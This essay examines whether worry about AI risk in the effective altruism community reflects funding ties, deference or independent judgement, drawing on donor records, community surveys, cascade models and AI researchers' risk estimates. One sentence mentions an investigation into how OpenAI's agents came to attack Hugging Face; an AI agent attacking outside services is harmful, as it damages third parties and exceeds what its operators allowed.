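Concern about AI became much more visible in the months after FTX collapsed. In the first half of 2023, FLI published its open letter calling for a pause, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned of the risks, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse, and that would have made people talk more about AI whatever happened to the grants. Open Philanthropy also quickly increased its funding for AI policy, so many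 of those who lost one donor could turn to another. The growing concern shows only that the field could do without Bankman-Fried, not that it could do without donors. Campos and Schiff cite his case only as a warning against relying on a few rich people.

A proper test would follow each of FTX's AI grantees after the company collapsed. Some found new funding and some presumably didn't. If those who didn't took other jobs but kept saying that AI was dangerous, the grants had paid for their time, not their opinions. If they stopped saying it, critics would have some of their best evidence that the money produces the belief. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, though most of what these people wrote before and after the collapse is public.

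Unlike groups that depend on grants, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a donor who can't take his money back. Its *Finances* page describes a large unconditional gift that Vitalik Buterin made in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment, and says FLI accepts no money from the big technology companies. When FLI called for a pause two years later, it had less reason than almost anyone in the field to please a funder, and it took a harder line than most organisations that depended on grants. It still had some reason to consider donors, since its contributions rose from $4.9 million in 2023 to $21.1 million in 2024. Buterin may also have chosen FLI because of its views, but financial security did not make its leaders less worried.

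### What Good Ventures won't fund

Coefficient Giving recommends grants, and for most of them Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, decides whether to pay. The two sometimes disagree. In late 2024 Muehlhauser said Good Ventures had told his organisation that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, though the boundary was fuzzy and might move. He thought reaching conservatives was urgent and neglected, so he recommended such projects to other donors. He believed there was enough money, perhaps tens of millions of dollars, but too few good proposals. In 2025 Coefficient's staff wrote that some conservative groups might do helpful work on AI policy but might not suit Good Ventures.

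One critic answered him that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. The critic also thought, but was unsure, that most of the projects it turned down never found another funder. Muehlhauser rejected the 95 percent figure, especially for his own team. By 2025 the figure was clearly out of date for the organisation as a whole. According to a letter from its chief executive, Coefficient Giving directed around $1 billion to all causes that year, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

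Some of the work that Good Ventures did not want to fund continued anyway. Muehlhauser said that his organisation had helped to move tens of millions of dollars from other donors within a year, partly to groups that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and $1.6 million for MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Good Ventures may never have refused either group, but the grants show that conservatives and pessimists had another funder to apply to. Groups that found no other donor would be harder to notice.

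The refusals Muehlhauser described had more to do with party politics than with opinions about AI risk. A conservative group that wants to work on catastrophic AI risk already shares the concern, and could spread it to people who distrust the rest of the field. A donor who mainly wanted to spread fear of AI would be eager to fund such a group. Good Ventures' reluctance suggests that it also cares about other things, and that a grantee can agree with it about AI and still be refused funding.

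Muehlhauser also said that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in a major way, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. If that is accurate, Open Philanthropy had no strict test of belief. However, many of those people could have been students and academics on small grants, and it is harder to tell whether a doubter could get $70 million. The critic guessed that people could criticise Open Philanthropy fairly safely, but might well lose a grant for publicly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures. Applicants can do little better than guess as long as the final decisions are private.

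### Funders with a stake in the companies

Four of the seven funders in the table have a connection to Anthropic's early investors. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) among the others. Politico also reported in 2023 that Moskovitz was an early investor. These sources don't show how much any of them owns today. The Dossier calls Moskovitz a major shareholder but gives no figure or source.

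The Dossier attributes the alarm to the stake, because regulation would protect Anthropic from competitors. Campos and Schiff have nearly the opposite worry, that close ties to the industry may keep the field's core organisations from funding anything too hostile to the industry's leaders. Some members of the community have similarly complained that fear of harming Anthropic makes it harder to campaign for safety policies in public. Muehlhauser responded to such suspicions by saying that the leading companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that several of his grantees regularly said so. Both theories are mainly about which policies the investors would prefer. A shareholder might want rivals to need licences or his own company to be treated mildly, but it isn't obvious why he would want the public to believe that its product could kill everyone.

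The sums involved could soon grow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the planned listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if the owners gave away a tenth each year, that would be roughly $40 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger said it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had basically no idea how much it would receive, since the donors are individuals. Coefficient is nevertheless preparing for the money, and cites the prospect of it as one reason to expand the field now.

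*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) points out that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies will then depend on what those companies are worth. Redwood is already close to that position. It helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, and it is funded largely by grants from a funder that hopes for donations from people at OpenAI's main competitor. A harsh report on OpenAI might not trouble such donors, but a successful campaign to halt AI development would cost them a lot of money. So if the prospect of future money affects the field's beliefs, it will probably push people towards thinking that the companies can manage the risk. If researchers kept calling for a halt after the companies went public, that would be fairly convincing evidence that they mean it.

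The smaller funders also have conflicts of interest. Two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's six main evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Their panel accounted for only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million, and almost all the rest came from a separate panel that included Zvi Mowshowitz. The fund publishes each panel's figures and most evaluators' names, so outsiders can at least see who recommended what.

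### Paying for journalism

Donors' money comes closest to what the public reads through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays reporters at well-known outlets. Besides Open Philanthropy's support, the center was due to receive $783,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, including a $200,000 matching pledge. According to The Dossier, Tarbell's grants average more than $7,600 per article and run as high as $20,000.

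Tarbell answers the charge of bias with a set of rules, which The Dossier reports but doesn't trust. Under these rules, donors have no involvement in the journalism, a panel of independent judges scores the applications, Tarbell's staff never see or shape a story before publication, and each funded article discloses the grant. If Tarbell follows them, neither donors nor Tarbell's editors can dictate a story's conclusions. The Dossier concedes that no public memo shows Tarbell giving reporters orders.

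Its better argument is that choosing which stories to pay for is a form of editorial power. When the judges disagree, Tarbell's own staff decide who gets the money, and the published criteria steer applicants towards subjects such as dangerous capabilities and the companies' safety pledges. The rules don't address this, and hardly could, since any programme with more applicants than money has to choose. A newspaper could end up with ten accurate articles about dangerous AI and none about useful AI, even if no one interfered with the writing.

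Some grants are openly meant to persuade. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists support for "Unmasking AI", an initiative that examines threats from AI and aims to raise public awareness and influence policy. Tarbell claims its grants have a different purpose. Its disclosure lines let readers identify the articles it has paid for, but not the proposals it turned down. If Tarbell published short descriptions of rejected pitches, with the applicants' permission, outsiders could check whether a reporter who wanted to write that the danger is exaggerated had the same chance as others of getting $7,600.

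## How members come by their beliefs, and how much they defer

A funder's records show whom it paid, but not how those people came to think that AI is dangerous. Better evidence comes from surveys of the community and from its members' long argument about how far to trust other people's judgement.

### Where people hear about EA

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly surveys the movement, asked respondents in 2024 where they had first heard of EA. Of these, 17.9 percent had heard of it from someone they knew, 15.8 percent through 80,000 Hours, and 12.7 percent through a book, article or blog post. The researchers also read 1,196 answers for signs of outreach. In 31 percent of cases, somebody had been promoting EA, for instance through an advertisement or a student group. In another 24 percent, the respondent had come across something that EAs had made. The other 45 percent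 involved neither, as when a friend mentioned EA in conversation.

Many of these routes don't begin with AI. Of the 220 people who gave details of what they had read, 35 percent named Peter Singer and 19 percent named William MacAskill. Their best-known introductory books are mostly about charity. Only 4 percent named Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong, where AI has always been a central topic, introduced 39 percent of respondents in 2014 but fewer than 10 percent in 2024. This fits Gleiberman's funnel, since many newcomers probably heard the case for worrying about AI only after they had begun to trust the people making it.

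80,000 Hours has become a more important route into EA as LessWrong has become less important. 80,000 Hours introduced 3 to 5 percent of survey respondents to EA in 2014 and 2015, and 25 percent of those who joined most recently. Of all respondents, 59 percent say it helped them get involved. These figures are somewhat inflated because 80,000 Hours also sent people to the survey. Without those people, the 59 percent drops to 53, which is still more than for any other source. If 80,000 Hours' staff change their minds about what matters most, a large share of future members will hear the new opinion first.

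### More involved, more worried

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, analyses the same survey's questions on which causes deserve resources, and Singer also cites the results. AI risks were a top priority for 35 percent of respondents and global health and poverty for 30 percent, whereas global health had been clearly ahead in 2015. AI and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey first included them.

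Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged with EA rated AI higher than the others did. Pedersen and Moss checked this against age, gender, ethnicity, student status and year of joining, and engagement still had the strongest relationship with people's priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a digest of the results, puts engagement "by far" ahead of the other predictors. The two groups also differ in how they got involved:

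| | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resources they would give to long-term causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Share they would give to helping people alive now | 29.6% | 45.8% |
| Say 80,000 Hours helped them get involved | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Say personal contact with EAs did | 60.9% | 26.5% |
| Say an EA group did | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| Say the EA Global conference did | 24.9% | 3.3% |

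Persuasion would produce this pattern. People who spend years in EA hear more of the case for worrying about AI than people who read one book about malaria nets, and if the case is good, more of them should accept it. Respondents who put AI first were also more likely to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most, and that they would support an intervention with a small chance of a huge benefit. Both premises give a person more reason to choose AI. But people may have picked up the premises and the conclusion together from the same friends.

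Selection would produce the same table. Suppose 30 of 100 newcomers put AI first. If nobody leaves and 20 of the others change their minds, half of the group will put AI first. If nobody changes their mind but 40 of the other 70 leave, 30 of the remaining 60 will put AI first, which is also half. A survey that reaches only those who stayed can't distinguish these cases. Researchers who worked on an earlier round suggested that people who favoured near-term causes might have dropped out while longtermists joined.

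Both things have probably happened. Selection can't account for all the members who told the 2019 survey that they had switched to long-term causes. To measure how much each process contributed, somebody would have to survey the same newcomers for several years, including those who leave.

80,000 Hours has given researchers an opportunity to distinguish changes in who joins from deference among existing members. In 2025, after the latest survey had gone out, it decided to focus on advanced AI. If people who find EA through 80,000 Hours now put AI first from the beginning, while those who arrive through GiveWell have much the same priorities as before, then the decision will have changed who joins without anyone having to change their mind or follow an order. If longstanding members rated AI higher soon after the announcement without learning anything new about AI, that would look more like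 deference.

### Whom members say they trust

The only survey to ask directly about deference dates from October 2022, when Sam Clarke posted *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* on the EA Forum and invited readers to fill in a short form. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level, such as being able to do all human work. Clarke suspected that few of those who quoted a date had worked it out themselves, and that they might all be treating one another's dates as independent evidence when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people."

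Ninety-one users of the EA Forum and LessWrong said on the form whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. Clarke and a co-author published the results in March 2023. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves, meaning that they relied on an independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Each was at least twice as common as any other answer. Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had suggested the survey, came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone further down. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order only slightly.

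Apart from themselves, respondents trusted five people most, and three of those (Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano) had ties to the field's largest funder. The organisers grouped the three together because their forecasts rested on similar assumptions. Anyone who wanted to know when powerful AI might arrive was therefore quite likely to consult people close to the main source of grants. This is good evidence of concentrated influence but not of a party line, because the people at the top of the list disagreed. One LessWrong user remembered Cotra's forecast as 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's as five to seven years away.

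Cotra's influence also has an explanation unrelated to money. She had published a long report, "bio anchors", which forecasts AI by comparing the computing power needed to train it with estimates based on the human brain. Readers can put their own numbers into it. One of Clarke's examples of honest reporting is a person who thought for half an hour, put in their own numbers, got 2030, and admitted not knowing whether the report's assumptions were sound. That person did some work of their own but deferred to Cotra about which numbers matter.

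The survey has serious weaknesses. Its 91 respondents were forum users who chose to take part, and they may not resemble the wider community. The organisers didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each name, or how much thought makes an impression independent. They warned that the people respondents trusted might themselves be deferring to someone higher up the list, in which case there was more deference than the tallies suggest. Respondents may also have overstated their independence because it is flattering to say that one thinks for oneself. After seeing the results, the LessWrong user who remembered those two forecasts suspected they had been too eager to claim an independent view. They wrote that they really had confusion, some intuitions, and beliefs picked up from the people around them.

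More importantly, the question was about when powerful AI will arrive, not whether it will be dangerous. A person could take the date from Cotra and still have thought hard about the danger for themselves. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since, or to have done the same for estimates of the risk.

If members had mostly taken the danger of AI on trust, many should struggle to reconstruct the argument for it, and there is some anecdotal evidence that they do. One EA Forum user reported that somewhere between 20 and 80 percent of EAs misunderstood Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. They thought it showed that AI would very probably have bad goals, when it shows only that this is possible. The range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but the user said a career adviser at 80,000 Hours had made the mistake.

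The same user had commented on a draft of an 80,000 Hours article which said that many experts "now" thought existing methods could lead to transformative AI. The user asked for evidence that the number was growing. A senior person at Anthropic replied that it was, and the sentence stayed in without a source. The article's author later said he had also relied on surveys of researchers and many other conversations, and conceded he should perhaps have added a footnote. The claim may well have been true, as the user also thought, but readers of the website could not tell how much it relied on what people in the industry had said.

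### How a queue of sensible people goes wrong

Clarke's worry has a well-known counterpart in economics. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how people who reason correctly can end up copying one another's mistakes. It defines an informational cascade as a situation in which it makes sense for a person to follow those who acted before her, regardless of her own information.

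In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private hint that is right more often than not. She can see what everyone before her chose, but not their hints.

1. The first person has nothing else to go on, so he follows his hint.
2. The second can work out the first person's hint from his choice. If hers agrees, she does the same. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and she tosses a coin.
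3. If the first two made the same choice, the third copies them even when his own hint points the other way. The first choice alone balances his hint, and the second is more likely to have come from a matching hint than from a lucky coin.
4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have made that choice anyway. She is in the same position as he was and copies too, and so does everybody after her.

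If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh.

Suppose each hint is right 70 percent of the time. After two people, there is a 59.5 percent chance that a correct cascade has begun, a 19.5 percent chance that a wrong one has, and a 21 percent chance that the question is still open. If it is still open, the process starts again, so the queue eventually settles on the right answer with probability 0.595/0.79, or about 75 percent. That is barely better than one person with one hint. If eleven people decided separately and took a vote, the majority would be right about 92 percent of the time. Adding a thousand people to the end of the queue wouldn't help, because their choices would reveal nothing about their own hints.

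These numbers describe only the model. Nobody has measured how good people's private evidence is in EA. The model also fits the community poorly in some ways. People in the queue see only earlier choices, whereas EAs publish their reasons, often at length. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if later people can also see the earlier hints, contrary evidence keeps accumulating, and enough of it will reverse the crowd's choice. People in the queue also choose only once, while EAs can revise their opinions for years, as Karnofsky did.

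But published reasons protect a community less than one might hope. Under Clarke's post, another user pointed out that a person who hears a technical argument for short timelines may think she is judging the argument when she is really trusting the speaker. She may also be hearing only one side. A second commenter described something close to a real cascade. In 2018 more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach some milestone, and when asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter traced the claim through a couple of them to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so the dozen had really been one source. The claim came true about a year later.

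The model fits decisions better than opinions. A student can see which organisations her friends have joined, but not the doubts they had when they joined. In the paper's example, a journal referee learns that two other journals have already rejected an article and takes this as a reason to reject it too. An EA grantmaker who hears that two colleagues have turned down a project is in much the same position. A good project has three chances of being funded if all three grantmakers judge it independently, but little more than one if the later two follow the first.

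According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, small shocks can't break agreement that is enforced by penalties for dissent, but a modest piece of public news can reverse a cascade, because everyone in it knows how little evidence it may rest on. This suggests testing the belief in AI risk by seeing whether modest contrary news reverses it. That hasn't really happened, since much of the most prominent news since 2022 has been about faster progress and worse accidents. Such news could sustain a cascade, but it would also persuade people who were thinking for themselves.

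### Counting opinions

Even without a queue, people who share sources tend to make the same mistakes, and a crowd of them knows less than its size suggests. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of opinions. Take n people whose estimates are equally reliable, and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

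n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

fully independent people. If r is 0, the formula gives n, so everybody counts. If r is 1, it gives 1, because they are all repeating one opinion.

If the errors of 91 people, the number who answered the deference survey, correlated at 0.3, the group would count as about three independent people (91/(1 + 90 × 0.3) = 91/28). A million people with the same correlation would also count as about three. At a correlation of 0.05, the 91 would count as between 16 and 17, so the result depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody has measured.

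Deference is only one cause of such a correlation. People who read the same books, attend the same invitation-only meetings or have similar training will make some of the same errors, even if each judges every argument for herself. The formula applies just as well to sceptical computer scientists who all studied the same subject and talk mainly to each other.

### Whether members should defer

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that in almost all cases a person should give her own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally well-informed person, and should give the views of real experts much more weight.

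Lewis's argument starts with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After they have discussed every consideration, Adam thinks a certain tree is 80 percent likely to be an oak, while Beatrice thinks 40 percent. An outsider who knows only this should say 60 percent, since he has no reason to favour either of them. Lewis says that Adam and Beatrice should also say 60, because each knows that the other is just as likely to be right, and it would be odd if the correct answer depended on which of them one happened to be. Adam may want to give extra weight to the shape of the leaves, which strikes him as decisive. But he already took the leaves into account when he said 80, so he would be counting them twice.

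The benefit grows with the number of people. If errors are independent, the average of ten people's guesses is about three times as accurate as one guess, and the average of a hundred is ten times as accurate. If errors correlate at 0.3, the average of a hundred is only about 1.8 times as accurate as one guess. Lewis accepts that independence matters. For example, he largely discounts the popularity of religious belief because believers mostly didn't reach it independently.

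Lewis thinks EAs are too quick to dismiss outside experts and too deferential to each other. Inside the community he saw "agreement approaching fawning obeisance" to a few thought leaders. The surveys partly support him. In 2024, respondents on average mildly disagreed that EA should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, and those who gave AI a high priority disagreed more. In the deference survey, people relied on published surveys of AI researchers less than the organisers had expected. The organisers were pleased, because forecasting isn't an AI researcher's job and many researchers had given inconsistent answers. That criticism is fair, but Lewis would ask why EA's own forecasters should be any better, and answering him would require their track records.

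Yudkowsky has written a book defending the other side. As Lewis summarises it, his case depends on experts' incentives in many fields being so bad that a careful outsider can do better, and on the outsider being able to tell which fields these are. Lewis doubts that outsiders can tell. In the discussion under his essay, he said he could see one big win for the rationalists, AI, and little else. That is a large concession in a debate about AI safety, because anyone who had followed Lewis's advice in 2005 would have dismissed the worry about AI along with nearly all the experts, and would have been slower to notice a problem that many of them now take seriously. Still, one memorable success is poor evidence that a habit of disagreeing with experts works, because people forget the failures.

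Carl Shulman, who had advised Lewis on the essay, took a position between them. He credited Yudkowsky with some striking successes but thought he was too ready to assume that whole fields were broken. He also argued that deciding who counts as a peer or a superior requires knowing a lot about the question itself. This seems to me the hardest problem for a newcomer to AI safety. Before she can defer to the experts, she has to decide whether they are the people who build AI, the people who study its dangers, or professional forecasters, and these groups give different answers. If she also leaves that choice to her friends, they will largely determine what she ends up believing.

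When Neel Nanda entered AI safety, people told him that he had to form an "inside view", a chain of reasoning of his own that didn't rest on trusting anyone. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, written while he was a researcher at Anthropic, he recalls that this made him so anxious that he almost gave up. He felt that before graduating he had to settle questions on which very clever people disagreed. He spent a year on three internships instead, and his opinions developed as he worked and asked researchers why they thought their work mattered.

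If senior members dictated beliefs, they probably wouldn't have given him that advice. But the advice can produce a different kind of conformity. Newcomers learn from it that borrowing an opinion is embarrassing, which gives them a reason to present borrowed opinions as their own. That makes surveys like Clarke's harder to trust.

Nanda doesn't think that independent views are especially accurate. He can easily find people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer, and he makes big decisions by "deferring a lot". His follow-up post, *Concrete advice for forming inside views on AI safety*, has a section headed "Inside Views are Overrated". He values inside views mainly because they motivate him and improve his research. If ten good researchers all believe different things, he says, an onlooker should perhaps give each a 10 percent chance of being right. But he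 thinks a young researcher will get more done by picking one of the ten and adopting that person's outlook completely, even though she would then be working hard on an idea that, on reflection, she thinks is probably wrong.

Nanda also admits that his own views rely heavily on trust in others. He once thought roughly that powerful AI was scary because smart people said so. Later he could explain the argument about unintended goals and power-seeking in some detail, but he still took it on trust that such AI would come at all, and that it would come from today's methods. Most people's beliefs about complicated subjects are probably like this, so it is hard to say simply whether someone reasoned their way to a belief or deferred. A member who says she was persuaded may be sincere about the parts she checked and still have taken the rest on trust.

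### Two numbers instead of one

Deference that helps an individual can harm the group. An EA Forum user described an unpublished simulation in which people take turns guessing a cow's weight, each combining her own observation with the average guess so far. Individuals did best when the average counted for about 78 percent of their guess. But the more everyone deferred, the more slowly the group approached the truth, because each guess added less new information.

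Lewis, Nanda and Clarke all suggest much the same remedy, which is to keep one opinion based on the arguments alone and another that allows for what everybody else thinks, and to say which one is being given. In Lewis's example, Adam's estimate is 80 percent and Beatrice's is 40. After hearing Adam's, Beatrice moves to 60 and tells people only that number. Charlie, whose own estimate is 40, then averages 80, 60 and 40 and gets 60, while the three original estimates average 53. He has counted Adam's estimate one and a half times, although nobody has done anything unreasonable. If Beatrice had reported her 40 as well, Charlie could have averaged the original estimates. Lewis therefore thinks that people should usually publish the opinion they formed from the arguments alone and act on the one that allows for other people's views.

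This is difficult in practice. The two opinions tend to blend over time, and few people seem to label theirs. A commenter on Clarke's post had spent a year asking people where their timelines came from. Most didn't answer, and some said they had just heard a lot of people say the same thing.

Another commenter proposed an experiment to measure deference without relying on self-reports. Researchers would ask EAs how likely they think a claim is, show them another person's estimate, and then ask again. If the two people have no evidence in common, the respondent should multiply their odds together. For example, someone who thinks a claim is twice as likely to be true as false, and who meets a stranger with the same opinion, should move to four to one. If both got the opinion from Ajeya Cotra, the respondent should stay at two to one. By varying who the other person was (a well-known EA, a professor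 from another field, a member of the public), the researchers could see whose opinions moved people too far.

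## How far members disagree, and whether outsiders reach the same view

Even without that experiment, anyone can observe how far members disagree, and each of the three views of the community predicts a different pattern. If a few people at the centre direct the concern, organisations should agree most closely on policy, because a director would care more about what organisations tell governments than about whether one employee privately puts the risk at 5 percent and another at 50. If members think independently, their opinions should vary widely on everything, and some members should conclude that the danger is small. If selection produced the agreement, members should agree that the problem is serious and argue about most other things, because worry about AI brought them together.

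Surveys of members can't fully separate the last two, because they miss people who decided that AI is fairly safe and left. The views of AI researchers and forecasters who never joined the community are therefore useful.

### Estimates inside the community

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed about 117 people working on long-term risk from AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Of the 44 who replied, the median answer was 20 percent to the first question and 30 percent to the second. One respondent put both chances at about 2 percent, while another put them at 98 and 96 percent.

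Bensinger predicted in 2017 that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10 percent to a claim much like his first question. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 he could check gave a probability that high. Opinions may have shifted in those four years, but even an insider seems to have overestimated how uniformly worried his colleagues were.

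The wording of such questions matters a great deal, because a future can be drastically worse than it might have been and still be pleasant. Bensinger's figures therefore aren't estimates of extinction. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) describes a poll of 135 researchers at similar organisations in August 2020. The 75 who replied gave a median chance of 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI. Respondents may also have felt pressure to conform by giving lower numbers than they believed. One person who answered a survey of this kind in 2020 later admitted feeling uneasy about giving honest numbers, because high ones might make the community look weird.

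The most recent figures come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The median answer was 25 percent. The middle half ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent.

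People who gave figures publicly in autumn 2026 differed just as much:

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half without naming a date, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records.
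- Nate Soares, MIRI's president, considers extinction the most likely outcome.

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent hardly shares a doctrine with someone who puts it at 95 percent. But nobody at the summit gave an estimate below 5 percent, and selection would produce this pattern of wide disagreement with no low estimates.

A critic who discussed the results online thought the organisers had made things worse. The critic said they had invited people partly because they agreed, given them memos by some of the group's most prominent figures, polled them, and then announced what the leaders of AI safety believed. The critic's example was that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources to go into preventing people from using AI to seize power, which several popular memos had argued for. An organiser replied that attendees had voted for those memos themselves, and that many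 had probably filled in the survey before reading them. Comparing early answers with late ones would help show whether the memos influenced the results.

### Stopping, slowing down or working from inside

Members argue openly about whether to work for the companies they fear. In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research began publishing video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises them. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, a figure he finds absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind advises viewers to be suspicious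 of her because the company pays her. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

Holly Elmore's complaint that EA trains people for Anthropic is part of the same dispute. One summit attendee made a milder version of the complaint, writing that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for AI companies. The attendee thought this was fine but that the field should do more.

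A second dispute is whether to stop AI development or only slow it down. Sam Altman agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, which more than 1,200 of their employees had already urged. Irving thinks this is too little. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem, and that any of them could simply stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also calls for a halt, but argues that it would require global coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. It quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation as a reason to stop his company's work.

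Campaigners and policy specialists also disagree about how public to be. ControlAI pays for popular videos, whereas Jeff Alstott of RAND promoted his licensing proposal in private. The summit's attendees could each name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Their leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. Attendees may have thought technical research already had enough money, but their priorities still differ from those of Coefficient Giving, which is expanding its technical grants as fast as it can.

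These opposing sides share some funders. Open Philanthropy has paid both MIRI and OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn has supported MIRI while investing in Anthropic. A donor who wanted the whole field to hold one position on policy would be unlikely to pay people to argue for a halt while also funding the companies they want to halt. If the field were centrally directed, groups with the same funder should be the most likely to agree, yet these groups disagree. The funding pattern fits better with concentrated influence, because a donor who is unsure which approach will work may back several and still decide which ones get a hearing.

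### What AI researchers answer

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and used 1,580 of them. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent.

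| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe from AI | 10% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on AI risk | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intend | 30% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% |
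| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | The same | 10% |
| Summit, 2026 | 59 leaders in the field | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

The researchers' median estimate doubled in a year, from 5 to 10 percent, but their opinions changed less than that. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People mostly answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps to 10 once half of them say 10 or more. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51 percent across the three wordings.

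A typical AI researcher takes the possibility seriously, though less so than a typical leader in AI safety. The two groups differ most at the low end. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1, 10 and 25 percent, so a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less. None of the summit's 59 put it that low. The summit's question covered every cause and stopped at 2100, so the two sets of answers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain the complete absence of such low answers at the summit.

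The researchers also don't draw the community's conclusions. In 2024, 72 percent wanted more safety research. But when AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. More thought that false information warranted substantial or extreme concern (83 percent) than thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals (46 percent). Portfolio also cites a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main worry. Only 3 percent named existential risk. Many researchers evidently give extinction a noticeable probability when asked about it but otherwise think about other problems.

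Opinion on the pace of AI development may have changed since. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and nearly 40 percent wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample was small, and the poll took place in a month full of alarming news. Even so, 48.5 percent of the respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

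### Who replies to such surveys

Nine out of ten people invited to take the survey in 2024 did not reply, and they may have cared less about the subject than those who did. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher who threw away an earlier invitation, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys probably attract junior people and people keen to be heard.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses part of this worry. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so hardly anyone could have quit because they objected to being asked about extinction. Even if everyone who left had been among the least worried, the medians would still have been 5 percent. These figures don't account for people who never opened the email.

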